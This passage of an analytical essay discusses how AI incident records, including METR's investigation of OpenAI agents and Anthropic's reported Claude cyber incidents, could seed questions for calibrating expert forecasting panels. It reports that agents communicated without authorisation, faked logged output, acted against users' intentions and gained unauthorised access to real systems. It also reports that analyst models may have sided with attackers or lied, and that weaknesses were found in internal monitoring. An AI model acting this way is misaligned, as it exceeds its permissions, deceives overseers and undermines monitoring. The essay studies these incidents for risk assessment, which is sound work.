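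The result might still be misleading if the researchers removed the wrong examples. OpenAI believes unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from legitimate training in teamwork, so removing only the examples of misbehaviour could leave its source in place. Retraining a large model is also expensive, so researchers would probably have to use smaller ones and hope they respond in the same way.

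For now, all the evidence that training contributed to the incident comes from OpenAI. The investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that the report mentions any other redaction important to its conclusions. Even so, outsiders have checked the link between training and the incident less than any other, though A considers it the most important. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the work but called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive, and suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigations of severe incidents.

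The records had some faults. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked some of the recorded output, though every case it saw was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two mean different logs. There was also too much text for people to read, so METR relied on analyst agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attackers. These analysts sometimes took the attackers' side too readily, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had lied. Simulated panels have the same circularity problem, which arises here because some of the attackers the model judged were copies of itself.

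### Forty-four incidents without a rate

According to The Decoder, METR's earlier risk report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) rates incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much it tried to hide this. Both ratings could become variables in a network.

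The 44 incidents are a useful list of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because there is no count of all the occasions when an agent could have misbehaved. They are also a poor basis for comparing the four companies, since any of them could have left the project without public notice, and each could redact or anonymise its own private information. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its judgement calls.

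Companies may be more willing to share totals than transcripts. The figures 198, 898 and 93% fill part of a table without revealing anyone's private data or the agents' reasoning. But even totals can be sensitive. OpenAI had METR leave out some quantities to protect its intellectual property.

### When the official explanation changes

Anthropic's incidents show why an organiser shouldn't treat a company's first explanation as the truth. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. According to *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by the Italian IT company noze, Anthropic described the incidents in July as closer to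 an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, but in September it withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

The first explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they described the systems they were attacking as simulated. Anthropic then showed the same evidence to fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, outside the original task. The copies judged that it came from real systems 79% of the time, whereas the model had recognised this in only 1% of its actions during the incident. The written reasoning was therefore a poor guide to what the model could have worked out, and an investigator who used it to fill in "the agent misunderstands the situation" would probably have identified the wrong cause.

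The number of incidents also changed, from three to four. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first three came from a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later widened the search and says it found the same three, a fourth, and nothing else of similar or worse severity. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are not independent evidence of how often models misbehave. One consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the total is four or seven depending on whether those runs are counted separately.

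In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) included unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to noze. By comparison, Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of roughly 141,000 runs. These figures don't contradict each other, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and may have counted milder actions. But someone who used either figure as "the probability of an incident" without recording the conditions could be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

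METR is due to investigate the Anthropic incidents as well, and noze reports that the agreement gives it wide access. As of 5 November, METR's list of publications had no report on them. The list did include a three-week test in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. This is another reason to be cautious about how much the missing monitors would have helped.

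### Closed incidents as seed questions

Closed incidents can provide seed questions for scoring A, B and C, and questions about counts are the safest. For example, the organiser could ask what share of the discussed tasks no model had ever solved (93%), or how many of the institute's 122 runs included unauthorised actions (10). Experts could give a range for each, as they do in Cooke's classical model.

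Questions about the official cause are much riskier. An expert who gave a probability of 0.8 to "mainly an operational failure" for Anthropic's incidents would have had a Brier score of 0.04 in August and 0.64 by the end of September for the same forecast. Scoring experts against a company's explanation can also reward them for agreeing with the company. To test judgements about causes, the organiser would do better to ask about experimental results, such as how much a model's behaviour changes with different instructions.

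Famous incidents make poor seed questions because many experts will have read the answers. Companies could supply unpublished incidents in confidence, but their own staff might recognise them. The organiser could excuse experts from questions about their own employer, as long as everyone still answers the same number of questions. Bad calibration is harder to detect from fewer answers, so a badly calibrated expert who answers fewer questions may get too high a score.

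Reporting laws may not add many incident records. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach, since OpenAI never intended to release it. Incidents inside companies, where developers use their newest models first, could therefore be among the least likely to reach an organiser.

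Models also change faster than expert panels can meet. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 and became public only in September. OpenAI shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face incident within weeks. An expert who does well on questions about such models may do badly on questions about their successors. Sidhu and colleagues raise a similar problem for causal labels, since a scheme based on the technology of a few years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Variables such as "the task is impossible" and "no monitor is running" should stay useful longer than ones tied to a particular model, but someone would still have to repeat the counts.

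Developers already repeat many of their safety tests on each new model, and organisers can avoid both problems by asking the panel to predict the results. Before a test runs, the organiser can describe it and ask how many of 100 runs will include an unauthorised action. The panel can give separate estimates for runs with and without a monitor, or for solvable and impossible tasks. Nobody can look up the answer, and the results may be available within days.
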